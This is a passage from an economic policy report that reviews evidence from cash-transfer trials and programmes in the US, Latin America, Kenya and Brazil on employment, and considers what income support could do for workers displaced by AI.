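The US trials paid far more. OpenResearch, a non-profit research group, gave 1,000 low-income people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payments raised recipients' household income by about 40%. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund the study. He had argued that future technology might make a basic income necessary. According to Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research, 58% of participants had jobs.

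Over the three years, recipients worked an average of 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Both groups averaged between 20 and 28 hours, so this is a fall of about 5%. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) estimated in the first version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the share of recipients working or looking for work was 2 percentage points lower than in the control group, and that partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did. Recipients did not move into better jobs.

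In a later version of the paper, Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients' income from other sources fell by about $2,000 a year. Recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, so their other income fell by about 18 cents for each extra dollar. Partners' lost earnings would add to that.

OpenResearch's study is one of at least 122 US pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) collected them in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Only 30 both assigned payments at random and published results on employment. On average, these 30 paid $7,177 a year, or 39.5% of recipients' household income, for 19 months. Their estimated effects on employment ranged from a fall of 18.9 percentage points to a rise of 20, and the average was a rise of 0.8.

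Most of that spread is probably noise. Half of the pilots paid 151 people or fewer. A simple comparison between two groups of about that size has a margin of error of around 11 percentage points even if nobody drops out, and on average 37% of participants dropped out. Corinth and Mayhew therefore looked separately at the four pilots with more than 500 recipients. Employment in these fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points, which implies an elasticity of −0.18.

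Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from a group that campaigns for guaranteed income, draws on more than 40 pilots to reach the opposite conclusion and stresses increases in full-time work. But it combines randomised trials with weaker designs and recipients' own accounts. Most pilots also ran while the US job market was recovering from the pandemic, when many people would have found full-time work without the cash. The four large pilots are better evidence, though far from perfect. The one in Los Angeles lost 55% of its sample. The Argument's *Giving people money helped less than I thought it would* reports that researchers found no significant effect on labour supply in Compton, California, where recipients got $500 a month for two years.

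In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly is running the longest trial. It promised every adult in 44 villages about $22.50 a month for 12 years, enough for basic needs, and gave other villages either the same monthly amount for two years or a single lump sum. *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya* (2023), by Abhijit Banerjee, Michael Faye and colleagues, reports that after about two years people did not work less overall. They did less wage work and spent the time on their own businesses.

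| Trial | Size of payment | Period measured | Employment | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROGRESA | 20–40% of consumption | About 18 months | No lasting change | No significant change |
| Nicaragua | About 20% of consumption | About two years | Up to 2.3 points lower, not significant | About five or six a week less per household |
| Honduras | About 4% of consumption | Under two years | 0.5–1.8 points lower, not significant; 3 points lower in the reanalysis | No significant change |
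| OpenResearch | About 40% of household income | Three years | 2 points fewer working or looking for work | 1.3 a week less per recipient |
| Four largest US pilots | $500–1,000 a month in the three described here | One to three years in those three | 3.2 points lower on average | Not pooled |
| Kenya, 12-year payments | About $22.50 a month per adult | About two years | Shift from wage work to self-employment | No overall fall |

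### Poverty or payment size?

Poverty is one explanation for the difference between the Latin American and US results. Baird, McKenzie and Ozler argue that the simple prediction that cash reduces work can fail in poorer countries. People there often cannot borrow, insure themselves or hire help, so cash can make it easier for them to work as well as reduce their need to. Banerjee and Duflo (2025) also draw on trials from around the world in *A guaranteed income won't stop people from wanting to work* to argue that fears of cash making people lazy are misplaced.

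Credit may be only part of this. In northern Ghana, Banerjee, Karlan and colleagues combined a grant programme with paid work making bags (*Does Poverty Change Labor Supply?*). They found that extra income made people work more. Better physical or mental health could explain the result, but access to credit could not. The US pilots also offer a little support, since employment effects tended to be more negative where recipients started with higher incomes.

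The other explanation is that the Latin American payments were too small for the effect to show, and that US workers had more scope to cut back. A day labourer in a Mexican village could not leave work to wait for a better job on $20 a month, but someone in Illinois with $1,000 a month could, especially when employers were short of staff.

The same modest income effect could have produced the results of both the large US pilots and the pooled trials, though people often present them as contradictory. If the elasticity of −0.18 from the US pilots also applied to the pooled trials, a payment worth 13.6% of consumption would cut employment by about 2.4%, or roughly 1.3 percentage points. That is within the interval that Banerjee and colleagues found.

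Payment size does not explain everything, however. Across the US pilots, Corinth and Mayhew found no sign that larger payments relative to income reduced employment more, although they could easily have missed such a pattern because the small pilots' results are so noisy. Hours worked fell in Nicaragua but not in Mexico, where the payment was at least as large. The Kenyan trial is the strongest evidence for the poverty explanation, because the payments were large by local standards and people still worked as much as before.

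Which evidence is the better guide for displaced workers in Brazil probably depends on who they are. A street vendor with no access to credit has more in common with the Mexican and Kenyan villagers, while a dismissed clerk in São Paulo is more like the US recipients. I expect a payment the size of OpenResearch's would reduce the clerk's work a little, if the clerk could find work.

### Full wages, taxes and lost careers

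None of these trials paid anything close to a good wage. The most generous US pilot relative to income paid 87% of recipients' previous household income, but only because those incomes were so low. None of the 30 pilots paid more than $1,000 a month. Research on US lottery winners, cited by Corinth and Mayhew, gives some idea of what larger sums do. Winners cut their earnings by 52 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income, about three times the figure from OpenResearch's trial.

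If the clerk who earned R$4,863 a month received half of that, R$2,432, regardless of later earnings, the payment would reduce those earnings by about R$440 a month at OpenResearch's rate of 18 cents per dollar. At the lottery winners' rate, the reduction would be about R$1,265, more than three-quarters of the pay from a minimum-wage job. Neither rate comes from Brazil or from people in the clerk's position, so the range mainly shows how uncertain the effect of a wage-sized payment is.

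Short trials may also understate how many people would leave their jobs if payments were permanent, because someone who knows the money will stop after a year or two has good reason to keep working. This objection applies less to PROGRESA than to the US pilots, because families joining PROGRESA could expect at least nine years of payments. Later results from the Kenyan villages receiving payments for 12 years should help show how longer payments affect work, though only in rural Kenya.

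A national programme would also pay everyone at once. If many people cut their hours, employers might raise wages and persuade some of them to work more again. A trial with 1,000 recipients spread over two states cannot detect this effect. Dennis Egger and colleagues came closer to measuring economy-wide effects in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), a study of one-off GiveDirectly grants across 653 Kenyan villages. The grants were worth more than 15% of the local economy, yet prices barely rose, and neighbours who received nothing also gained as recipients spent the money. But the cash came from foreign donors, whereas a government that taxed some citizens to pay others would also take spending out of the economy.

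Those taxes could affect work more than the payments do. Recipients in the trials did not face a higher tax rate to fund their payments. AEI's *New study exposes the problem with unconditional aid* puts the cost of $12,000 a year for every US adult at over $3 trillion. It argues that Congress would probably phase the benefit out as earnings rose, and that this would reduce employment by more than the trials suggest. It is right that the reduction would be larger, but the trials don't show how much larger.

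PROGRESA, OpenResearch and GiveDirectly chose people because they were poor or lived in poor places, not because they had just lost a career. A laid-off accountant may spend a year looking for a similar job, retrain, or give up, and a payment could affect each choice differently. OpenResearch's recipients did not find better jobs. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes cash alone will help people move into new work, but most of the recipients were not starting again in a new occupation.

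The Latin American trials also took place in villages where few people had formal jobs to leave, so they could not have detected a move from formal to informal work. *Bolsa Família and Household Labour Supply* (de Brauw, Gilligan and colleagues, 2013), a non-randomised study, found such a move in Brazilian cities.

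## Studies of national programmes and employment

Unlike the Latin American trials, national programmes reach many city dwellers who move in and out of formal work. In Brazil, researchers can follow these people through government records. Employers report every formal job to a register, RAIS, which researchers link to Bolsa Família payment records and the Cadastro Único through a shared identification number. But Brazil never assigned the transfers at random, so researchers have to compare recipients with people or places that did not receive them for reasons unrelated to their job prospects.

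### Comparing without a lottery

Some studies use a design called regression discontinuity, which compares families just above and just below an eligibility cutoff. If a programme admits everyone who scores below 50 on a poverty index, a family scoring 49 probably lives much like one scoring 51, but only the first gets paid. A sudden change in employment at that score is therefore likely to come from the payment. The result applies to families near the cutoff, who are usually the best-off of those the programme reaches.

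The design is unreliable if families can choose which side of the cut-off they fall on. In Brazil they can partly do this, because eligibility depends on the income they declare. *Household Entrepreneurship on a Safety Net*, a 2026 presentation, shows declared incomes bunching just below the Bolsa Família cut-off where families would lose the most. Fruttero, Leichsenring and Paiva (2020), in *Social Programs and Formal Employment*, ruled out the method for Bolsa Família because of such manipulation.

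Another common design, called difference in differences, compares how two groups change after a reform that gave one group more than the other. Suppose formal jobs grow by 10% in towns that received many new places in a programme and by 8% in towns that received few. Researchers take 8% as the growth that would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the extra places is 2 percentage points. This assumes that jobs would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the reform, even if one group was richer. Researchers check whether the rates matched before the reform. A match supports the assumption but can't rule out a later shock that hit only one group.

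When there is no suitable reform to study, researchers can match recipients with non-recipients of similar age, schooling and family size. Matching is the weakest of these designs because it cannot account for differences that are not recorded in the data, such as a job offer that one family is expecting.

### Formal work under the smaller Bolsa Família

In *Bolsa Família and Household Labor Supply*, de Brauw, Gilligan and colleagues (2015) used a form of matching and found no change in the total work of recipient households in Brazil, but a large shift of hours from formal to informal jobs in cities. They attributed the shift to the programme's income test, which relies on formal earnings. There was no such shift in the countryside, where formal jobs have a larger pay advantage, though women there worked fewer hours and men worked more.

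Other research from the same period reached different results. Ana Luiza Barbosa and Carlos Henrique Corseuil used Brazil's national household survey in *Conditional Cash Transfer and Informality in Brazil* (2014) and found that Bolsa Família did not affect whether recipients held formal or informal jobs. *The impact of the Bolsa Família Program*, a study of more than three million low-income people, found that recipients were 7–10% less likely than non-recipients to leave a formal job at any given time. The programme may not be the cause, because people who take a formal job despite the risk to their benefit may be unusually keen to keep it.

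Fruttero and colleagues had a better comparison because they used a change that families could not have prepared for. In July 2007 the government raised the income limit from R$100 to R$120 per person without notice. Their sample was 72,781 adults whose families became eligible. Only about a third of these families joined the programme, largely because the national budget and the number of places in each municipality were limited.

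In the study period of 2010 and 2011, 33% of the entrants held a formal job at some point, compared with 29% of similar people who had qualified but not got in. The gap was widest among people aged 25 to 34, at 6.4 percentage points, and there was no clear gap among those over 45. The money may have helped younger people pay for a job search, while older people with long informal careers may have struggled to interest formal employers.

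Part of the gap existed before the payments, though. In 2007, 22.6% of the entrants had formal jobs, compared with 20.0% of the others. When Fruttero and colleagues combined matching with a comparison of changes since 2007, the effect shrank to 1.7 points in 2010 and 1.9 in 2011. These estimates are more believable than the original gap. They are small but positive, whereas critics of the programme expected a negative effect.

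Many recipients had no formal job to give up. About three-quarters of the 34.3 million working-age people on the register in 2008 never held a formal job between 2006 and 2011. An income test can still discourage such people from taking their first one.

### Uruguay, Argentina and Ecuador

Researchers have found clearer harm to formal employment in Uruguay. In *The Anatomy of Behavioral Responses to Social Assistance When Informal Employment Is High* (2021), Marcelo Bérgolo and Guillermo Cruces compared families on either side of the vulnerability-index cut-off for the country's family allowances. They found that the allowance reduced registered employment by about 8 percentage points. Most of the people affected worked without registration instead, and a smaller number stopped working. The effect was largest among people with a middling chance of holding a formal job.

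A family in Uruguay could lose its allowance if its wages exceeded a ceiling. The government could check registered wages against social security records, so an unregistered job carried much less risk of losing the allowance.

In Argentina, a registered job makes a parent ineligible for the Asignación Universal por Hijo, the child allowance introduced in 2009. Santiago Garganta and Leonardo Gasparini compared informal workers who had children with similar workers who had none, in *The Impact of a Social Program on Labor Informality* (2015). After 2009, the parents became less likely to move into registered jobs. But registered workers did not give up their jobs to claim the allowance, and many had little to gain because they already had a family allowance through their employment. Informal workers with children may have felt more certain of losing the child allowance if they took a registered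 job than of receiving the family allowance.

Ecuador's Bono de Desarrollo Humano determined eligibility with a poverty index based on household characteristics, so a formal wage did not directly threaten the payment. In *The Effect of Welfare Payments on Work* (2019), Mariano Bosch and Norbert Schady compared families near the eligibility cut-off. They found no overall fall in work, but women who received the money spent somewhat less time in formal jobs. Some women may have used the money to wait longer between jobs, which would be an income effect.

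### Jobs created by recipients' spending

Comparing eligible and ineligible families within a town misses any jobs that recipients' spending creates. If a mother buys more at the corner shop and the owner hires an assistant, the assistant may come from either group. Counting such jobs requires comparing whole towns.

*Cash Transfers and the Local Economy* (Gerard, Naritomi and Silva, 2025) studies a 2009 reform that increased the number of Bolsa Família families by 17%, or almost two million. The government raised its estimate of the number of poor families by 18% because incomes near the poverty line are unstable, so more families fall into poverty over time than a survey finds on any one date.

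At the same time, Brazil's statistics agency changed how it divided the places among municipalities. It had relied on poverty counts from the 2000 census, updated for population growth. In 2009 it switched to a statistical model that predicted local poverty, and at the next revision it went back to census counts. Some municipalities gained many more places than others because of a formula used only once.

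Gerard and colleagues calculated the difference between each of 5,076 municipalities' actual quota and what it would have been under the old formula. They compared the half that gained most from the switch with the other half. Average quotas rose by 30.2% in the first group and 0.7% in the second. Before the reform, the two groups had similar incomes and unemployment, and their formal employment had moved in parallel since 2007.

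In 2010 and 2011, private formal employment was 2–3% higher in the municipalities that gained places than it would have been without them. The 2% estimate is statistically significant, while the 3% estimate, from a different calculation, is borderline. The effect took time to appear and was larger in the second year, perhaps because shop owners waited to see whether the extra sales would last.

Who got the new jobs helps show whether employment grew because of local spending or because recipients changed their own behaviour. By 2011, people whose families had never received Bolsa Família during the study period accounted for 63% of the increase in formal jobs. If the programme had mainly helped recipients look for work, recipients should have taken most of the jobs. All the growth came from shops, services and other businesses that sell locally, and from jobs paying less than two minimum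 wages. Wages did not rise for people employed throughout, which suggests that plenty of others were willing to work at the going rate.

Gerard and colleagues also looked for disincentives directly. The number of families registered with incomes below the limits rose by 2.9% in the municipalities that gained places, relative to the others. About a quarter of the additional spending went to families that had changed their behaviour to qualify. These families may have registered for the first time, hidden income or worked less.

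To isolate the work response, the study compared people near the income limits and found lower formal employment and earnings where the benefit was higher. Since families can adjust the income they declare, the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. A transfer can therefore make some recipients less likely to take a formal job even as their town gains formal jobs overall.

Household surveys from 744 municipalities suggest that this was more than existing informal jobs becoming formal, since total employment among people aged 18 to 60 rose by 1.2 percentage points. Local GDP was 1.8% higher by 2011, including additional tax revenue worth 0.4% of GDP.

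There was one additional low-wage formal job for every $9,799 a year in transfers, or 3.67 times the annual minimum wage. These jobs were a by-product of giving money to poor families, though the same amount per job would be expensive for a job-creation scheme. Gerard and colleagues estimate from the employment figures that each real of transfers raised output by R$1.46–1.95. They get about R$5 from official local GDP figures but think this is probably too high, because statisticians have to estimate much of a municipality's output.

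The tax revenue and extra output also raise the programme's estimated value for money. Economists sometimes divide what people would be willing to pay for a policy by its net cost to the government, so a transfer with no side effects scores 1. The 2009 expansion scores about 0.75 if one counts only people's efforts to qualify, and 2.5 if one adds the local effects. *Welfare Analysis of Changing Notches* (Bergstrom, Dodds and Rios, 2025) uses evidence on how incomes bunch around Bolsa Família's limits to study a different reform of the programme, and estimates a score of 0.90–1.12. The case for a score well above 1 therefore depends on how much weight one gives to the local jobs.

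The effect on jobs is less certain than the effect on output. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of Cash Transfers*, Mendes, Miyamoto and colleagues (2024) compared Brazilian states between 2004 and 2019, using a method that typically predicts each region's extra money from national changes in a programme. In their July 2026 revision, a state that received additional transfers worth 1% of its GDP grew 2–3 percentage points more than the others. Informal employment rose but formal employment did not, and total employment barely changed. Mendes and colleagues conclude that most of the growth came from higher productivity.

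Gerard and colleagues studied one expansion during a boom, while the other study covered 16 years, including a deep recession. Formal employers may have been readier to hire in the boom, though nobody has shown that this explains the difference in results. Both studies compare outcomes between places. The government paid for the 2009 expansion from its general budget and international loans, without raising taxes at the time. If it had taxed other households instead, those households would have spent less, offsetting some of the gain.

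### The poorest families and their children

In 2012 the government began topping up the income of any family that still had less than R$70 per person after its usual benefits. A family with R$50 per person, for example, received another R$20 for each member. Since every extra real of declared income reduced the top-up by one real, the withdrawal rate was 100%. Standard theory predicts that people facing this rate will work less.

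Best, Lobel and Neto (2026), in *Cash Transfers and Productive Inclusion*, compared people whose incomes before the reform were below R$70 per person with people just above that line. Employment rose by 4.8% among those below it, and their total earnings rose by 5%. They were also 8% less likely to go into hospital, and the chance of a death in the household fell by 14%. Hospital admissions for undernutrition fell by 38%, and recipients spent about 50% more on medicine.

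Best and colleagues argue that people who cannot afford enough food or medicine are less able to work, and that the money removed this obstacle. The health results make the argument plausible. Formal employment in the two groups had also moved together before 2012, but very low incomes often recover without help. The high withdrawal rate may have mattered little because the government could rarely detect informal earnings.

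Nobody should expect the same response from a clerk who was healthy and well fed until the day of dismissal.

Bolsa Família might also raise employment a generation later by keeping children in school. *Mobilidade Social no Brasil* (2023) followed children aged seven to 16 in recipient families from December 2005 to 2019. Of these 11.6 million children, 44.7% held a formal job at least once between 2015 and 2019, according to Correio do Povo de Alagoas' *45% of the 'children of Bolsa Família' entered the formal labor market* (2023). That figure includes those who held only a single short job, and it does not show how many would have held a formal job without the programme.

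*The long-run effects of conditional cash transfers* (Laguinge, Gasparini and Neidhöfer, 2026) develops a method for estimating these effects without following the same people over time. An earlier version (2025) reports evidence consistent with a positive effect on former beneficiaries. This is better evidence than the 44.7% figure because it includes a comparison. But it concerns people who grew up with the transfer, whereas displaced adults have already completed most of their schooling.

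### The dispute over larger benefits

Most of the studies so far concern a much smaller benefit than Brazil pays today. The government set a minimum of R$400 per family in December 2021 and raised it to R$600 in August 2022. The new Bolsa Família kept that minimum in 2023 and added supplements for children. As employment recovered from the pandemic, fewer people were working or looking for work than in 2019, and economists began to debate whether the transfers had caused the decline.

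Daniel Duque, an economist at the research institute FGV Ibre, argued in August 2024 that the transfers had reduced participation among vulnerable people. He used the share of adults in each area to predict where transfers would grow most, then compared participation across areas. Hecksher replied in *Observações sobre emprego, Bolsa Família e metas nacionais* in April 2025 that participation might fall anyway in areas with older populations. Duque's charts also began in 2019, so readers could not check whether participation trends already differed across areas before then. These objections are serious, but they show only that Duque's estimate could be wrong.

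Hecksher points out that labour force participation includes both people with jobs and people looking for them. In 2024, 58.6% of Brazilians aged 14 or over had jobs, the highest share since the current survey began in 2012. Participation was below its 2019 level because fewer people were unemployed. But employment in the poorest fifth of the population fell by 2 percentage points between 2019 and 2023. Hecksher attributes the whole fall to a decline in low-paid or unpaid informal work, while formal private employment rose.

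None of this shows what effect the transfers had. FGV IBRE's *Transições educacionais e etárias e seus reflexos no mercado de trabalho brasileiro* notes that low unemployment can partly result from people giving up looking for work. Comparing income groups over time is also difficult because people who lose their jobs tend to fall into the poorest fifth. The government reports on gov.br that recipients held about a million formal jobs in 2024, but many of them would have found work in such a strong job market regardless of the benefit.

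FGV Ibre made a stronger claim in August 2025, which the industry federation Findes summarised in *Estudo da FGV revela impacto negativo do Bolsa-Família sobre mercado de trabalho* (2025). The study compared groups that were and were not eligible in 2023. Coverage in the eligible group rose by 20 percentage points, while labour force participation fell by 11%, employment by 12% and formal work by 13%. The effects were concentrated among men, especially those aged 14 to 30, and the study found none among women. Some able young people stayed in education instead of working, which could raise their later earnings.

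An 11% fall is surprisingly large. It would be about six percentage points at the 55% participation rate that Ipea later reported for recipients in early 2022. If the whole fall came from newly covered people, who made up 20% of the group, three in ten of them would have stopped working or looking for work. Families already in the programme also got much larger payments, so the response could have been spread over more people. But either the response was much stronger than under the old programme, or the two groups were changing for other reasons.

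The latest study, from Ipea, is Vale and Soares's *O efeito do aumento no valor das transferências de renda* (2026). It followed the same people from early 2022 to early 2023, before and after the minimum benefit rose from R$400 to R$600, and matched people in families that received the benefit at both dates with similar people in families that received it at neither. The increase reduced labour force participation by 2.2–4.7 percentage points. Those who stayed in work cut their hours by at most one a week, and the share of workers in formal jobs did not change.

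The effect is not small relative to the money, although Vale and Soares call it small. In their main example, participation was 52.3%, about 6% below the 55.5% they would have expected without the increase. Recipients in the labour force had an average household income of about R$500 per person before the transfer. For a household of three, the additional R$200 raised total income by about 10%, so the elasticity is between −0.5 and −0.6. The lower end of the pooled trials' range implies a rough elasticity of −0.2, so this is nearly three times as large. Some of the difference comes from counting people who stopped looking for work as well as people who left jobs.

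The estimate may also be too high. The recipient group excluded families that left the programme because someone found a good job, and the comparison group excluded families that joined because someone lost a job. Both exclusions would make recipients' participation look lower relative to the comparison group's. But the study ended only about seven months after the increase, and some people may have taken longer to respond.

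Ipea and FGV Ibre also seem to disagree about who stopped working. Women made up 43% of the recipients who had been in the labour force, but 61% of those who left it. About a third of those who left gave housework or care as the reason, and only 5% said they did not want to work. Vale and Soares conclude that the money let women with heavy caring duties escape very poor jobs. That may be true, but women with young children are also more likely to leave the labour force when transfers have not increased. We therefore cannot tell from these figures who left because of the money, and FGV Ibre could still be right that young men responded more.

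Both studies find that the larger benefit reduced participation, even though Vale and Soares wrote partly to answer critics of the programme. The studies disagree more sharply about formal work. FGV Ibre found a 13% fall, while Ipea found no change in formality among people still working. Consistent with Ipea's finding, formal employees made up only 4% of those who left the labour force, compared with 13% of all recipients in it. But because Ipea's study left out new entrants, it could have missed people who turned down a formal job to qualify for the programme.

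### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Comparison | Formal work | Total work or participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Brauw and colleagues | Recipient households and similar ones | Hours moved to informal jobs in cities | No change in total hours |
| Fruttero and colleagues | Newly eligible people who did and did not get in | 1.7–1.9 points higher | Not measured |
| Bérgolo and Cruces (Uruguay) | Families around an index cut-off | About 8 points lower | A smaller fall |
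| Gerard and colleagues | Municipalities that gained more or fewer places | 2–3% more jobs | Employment 1.2 points higher |
| Mendes and colleagues | States that received more or less money | No significant change | Little change |
| Best and colleagues | People below and just above the extreme-poverty line | Higher | Employment 4.8% higher |
| FGV Ibre, reported by Findes | Eligible and ineligible groups in 2023 | 13% lower | Participation 11% lower |
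| Vale and Soares | Continuing recipients and similar non-recipients | No change among workers | Participation 2.2–4.7 points lower |

Some of these results are compatible because the studies measure different things. A recipient may turn down a formal job while a neighbour takes one at a busier shop. Bérgolo and Cruces would count only the recipient's decision, while Gerard and colleagues would count both.

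The effect of an income test on formal work also depends on how easily the government can see earnings. In the 2000s, Brazil compared its register with employment records only occasionally, and families had to update their details every two years. A recipient could sometimes take a formal job and keep the benefit for months, which weakened the disincentive to work formally. Brazil now matches its records more thoroughly, so the early studies may understate the disincentive today.

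The sharp cut-off has the opposite effect. Under the early Bolsa Família, and in Uruguay, a family that crossed the income limit could lose the whole benefit. Brazil's protection rule now reduces that loss for many families, at least for a time.

The average benefit was R$95 a month in 2010, about 19% of the minimum wage. By November 2026 it had risen to R$783.63, according to PortalR3, or about 48% of that year's minimum wage of R$1,621. Brazil's federal audit court warned in 2024 that the programme was discouraging formal work, according to Findes, and recommended a redesign. FGV Ibre proposed cutting the basic benefit and using the savings for mothers of young children and for young people who had left school to earn money.

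The old finding that Bolsa Família does not reduce work is no longer reliable. A modest fall in participation is now more likely than no effect, though the estimates vary too widely to say much about its size. Evidence from Chile suggests that the average may also hide opposite responses among different groups. *Mothers' labor supply and conditional cash transfers* reports that when Chile made its main conditional transfer much more generous, older mothers became more likely to work, while those aged 18 to 24 withdrew from the labour force.

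The increase in employment that Best and colleagues found should shrink as payments grow, because extra cash improves a family's health less when the family can already afford food and medicine. The spending effect should remain, since larger payments also put more money into local shops, but it will create fewer jobs when most people who want work already have it. Hecksher found that the real earnings of workers in the poorest fifth rose by 9.5% between 2019 and 2023, compared with 1.2% for all workers. In a job market like that, extra spending may raise wages or prices more than employment.

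### Local spending when AI removes the jobs

The 2009 expansion worked partly because people were available to fill new jobs. Gerard and colleagues found that transfers created more formal-sector jobs in municipalities with a history of high unemployment. If AI replaced a town's office clerks, people would again be looking for work. Transfers would help shops and cafés keep their customers, which would protect jobs that AI had not directly affected.

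Suppose 100 clerks in a town lose jobs paying R$4,863 a month, and the government pays each of them half that amount. The payments come to R$2.9 million a year. At the 2009 ratio of one low-wage formal job for every 3.67 annual minimum wages, that would support about 41 local jobs. But the lost wages would have supported about 82. The payments would prevent half of the further job losses, and the town would still lose about 41 local jobs on top of the original 100. Clerks probably save more than Bolsa Família families and spend more on goods from elsewhere, so the estimates of 41 and 82 are both likely to be too high.

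An employer who lays people off in a recession may rehire them once customers return. But if AI does a clerk's work more cheaply, the employer has no reason to rehire the clerk, however much local spending rises. The clerk would have to move into work that people still do, such as cooking, care or building repairs. This clerk earned three minimum wages, while all the formal jobs created after 2009 paid less than two.

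The local effect would weaken further if AI and other automation spread to the shops and services. If a shop needed half as many staff for the same sales, the payments to the 100 clerks would support about 20 jobs instead of 41. The clerks could still buy what they needed, but more of their spending would go to the owners and suppliers of the machines, who may not live in the town or even in Brazil.

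## What happened when many people lost income at once

Latin America came closest to sudden mass displacement of workers in 2020, when the pandemic cut off millions of people's earnings within a few weeks. Santos Garcia and colleagues count 468 emergency social protection measures in the region by the end of 2021. Brazil's Auxílio Emergencial ("Emergency Aid") alone paid 68 million people, about a third of the population.

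The pandemic provides good evidence on how fast a state can find and pay people who have lost their income. But much of the lost work came back, so evidence on lasting displacement has to come from Brazilians who lost formal jobs and from regions where foreign competition or robots used abroad hurt local industries.

### From a bill to a payment in two weeks

On 25 March 2020 a congressman added the Emergency Aid to a bill on disability and old-age benefits that had already passed its committees. Congress approved the bill five days later, and the first payments went out on 8 April. *Auxílio Emergencial*, a World Bank study by Morgandi, Falcão and colleagues (2021), cites a comparison of 85 schemes in 53 countries in which this was the sixth-fastest response.

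The aid was for adults without a formal job. IMDS's *Pobreza monetária no Brasil* (2024) lists the main rules. An applicant's family could have an income of up to half a minimum wage per person (R$522.50) or up to three minimum wages in total (R$3,135), far above the Bolsa Família limit. Applicants could not be receiving unemployment insurance or any other federal benefit except Bolsa Família, and their taxable income in 2018 could not exceed R$28,559.70.

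People entered the programme in three ways:

- The government automatically moved 19.5 million people from Bolsa Família to the new benefit because it paid them more.
- It also automatically accepted 10.5 million people who were on the Cadastro Único but not in Bolsa Família.
- Everyone else had to apply through a phone app or website built by Caixa, the state-owned bank. About 57 million did so, and 38.2 million qualified.

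More than half the recipients came from outside the register. Dataprev, a state-owned data company, checked each person against 17 government databases at first and more than 40 by the end. Caixa opened free digital savings accounts for recipients, so they did not need an existing bank account.

| Period | Standard monthly payment | Single mothers | People paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–August 2020 | R$600 | R$1,200 | 68.3 million |
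| September–December 2020 | R$300 | R$600 | 56.8 million |
| January–March 2021 | None | None | None |
| April–October 2021 | R$250, or R$150 for people living alone | R$375 | 39.4 million |

In 2020 two adults in the same family could each receive the standard payment, while in 2021 only one could.

The first payments were worth 57% of the minimum wage and, according to Morgandi and colleagues, about two-thirds of what recipients had earned from work in earlier years. In a 2020 World Bank simulation, which Brazil's social ministry later quoted, R$600 fully offset the income shock for the poorest 60% of the population.

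The clerk from the earlier examples would have received nothing, because someone who earned three minimum wages throughout 2018 had a taxable income of about R$34,000, which was above the limit. Losing income later did not make that person eligible. Morgandi and colleagues criticise this test because income from a past year does little to identify who is in need after a sudden shock. Even without the test, R$600 would have replaced only 19% of the clerk's wage.

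The application deadline also excluded people who needed the aid later. Applications closed on 2 July 2020, and the 2021 round was open only to people who had been receiving the aid in December 2020. A worker dismissed in March 2020 who drew four or five months of unemployment insurance would have been too late to apply when it ran out. AI would probably displace people over several years, so a programme with a single enrolment period would miss most of them.

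### Poverty before and after the cut

*Um país na contramão* (Souza, Hecksher and Osorio, 2022) estimates monthly poverty rates from Brazil's household survey, using a line of R$292 per person a month. The rate was 15.1% in February 2020 and rose to 17.2% in March. By August it had fallen to 7.0%, the lowest on record, during a deep recession. Without social transfers, it would have peaked at 24.3% in May.

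Like Ipea's earlier estimates for Bolsa Família, this calculation ignores any effect of the money on earnings. Without the aid, some people would probably have gone out to work more, despite the virus. Others would have earned less, because recipients' spending kept shops and suppliers going. BSI Economics' *Brazil* cites an estimate that GDP would have fallen by 8.4–14.8% in 2020 without the aid, instead of by 4.1%. The aid cost about 4% of GDP, so this estimate implies that each real raised output by R$1.1–2.7. The lower end is easier to believe, because recipients could not spend money at the many businesses that were unable to open in 2020.

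Inequality also fell. *Com auxílio emergencial, Brasil tem a menor desigualdade da história*, from the business school Insper, reports that the Gini index dropped below 0.50 for the first time on record and attributes 86% of the fall to the aid. The index runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for complete inequality. Botelho (2020) found that 26% of recipients in October 2020 were in the upper half of the income distribution. That would be a serious targeting error in an anti-poverty programme, but a scheme for displaced workers would need to reach many such people.

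The gains disappeared quickly. The government halved the payments in September and stopped them in January 2021, and by March poverty had reached 18.7%, the highest in a monthly series that begins in late 2011. When smaller payments started in April, poverty fell to 16.1%. It averaged 15.7% for 2021 as a whole, up from 12.8% in 2019. Souza and colleagues attribute the increase to transfers shrinking faster than the labour market recovered.

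Brazil's government had planned for a crisis of three months. In October 2020 the economy minister, Paulo Guedes, denied any plan to extend the aid into the next year (Nascimento and Proni, 2022, *O debate enviesado sobre renda básica universal no Brasil*). Six months later the second wave of infections forced the government to bring the aid back. A government facing AI displacement would also have to guess how long the losses would last, and it could also underestimate.

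### Errors, fraud and wrongful refusals

To pay this fast, the government had to trust what applicants declared about their income and household. The federal audit court's *Balanço da Fiscalização do Auxílio Emergencial* (TCU, 2022) estimates that R$54 billion of the R$293 billion paid in the 2020 rounds was improper. It also estimates that 7.3 million recipients did not qualify and that 6.4 million women received the double payment without being single mothers.

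The auditors may have overestimated the number of ineligible recipients, because they compared the number of recipients with the number of people who would have qualified in the 2019 household survey. Incomes fell sharply in 2020, so some of the people who appeared ineligible had probably become poor enough to qualify. Checks against other records give a firmer minimum. By August 2020, these checks had identified 3.7 million ineligible recipients, about 5% of the total, including more than 700,000 civil servants and military personnel and more than 60,000 people who had died.

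Eligibility checks improved over time. At first officials checked only when someone applied, so a recipient who later found a formal job kept receiving payments. Monthly checks began in October 2020, and the first one removed 591,000 people. Congresso em Foco's *Fraudes no auxílio emergencial somaram R$100 milhões em quatro meses* reports an error rate of 0.31% among about 39 million recipients, a number that matches the 2021 round. That low rate seems to cover only errors that show up in official records, and there was still no record of what informal workers earned in 2021.

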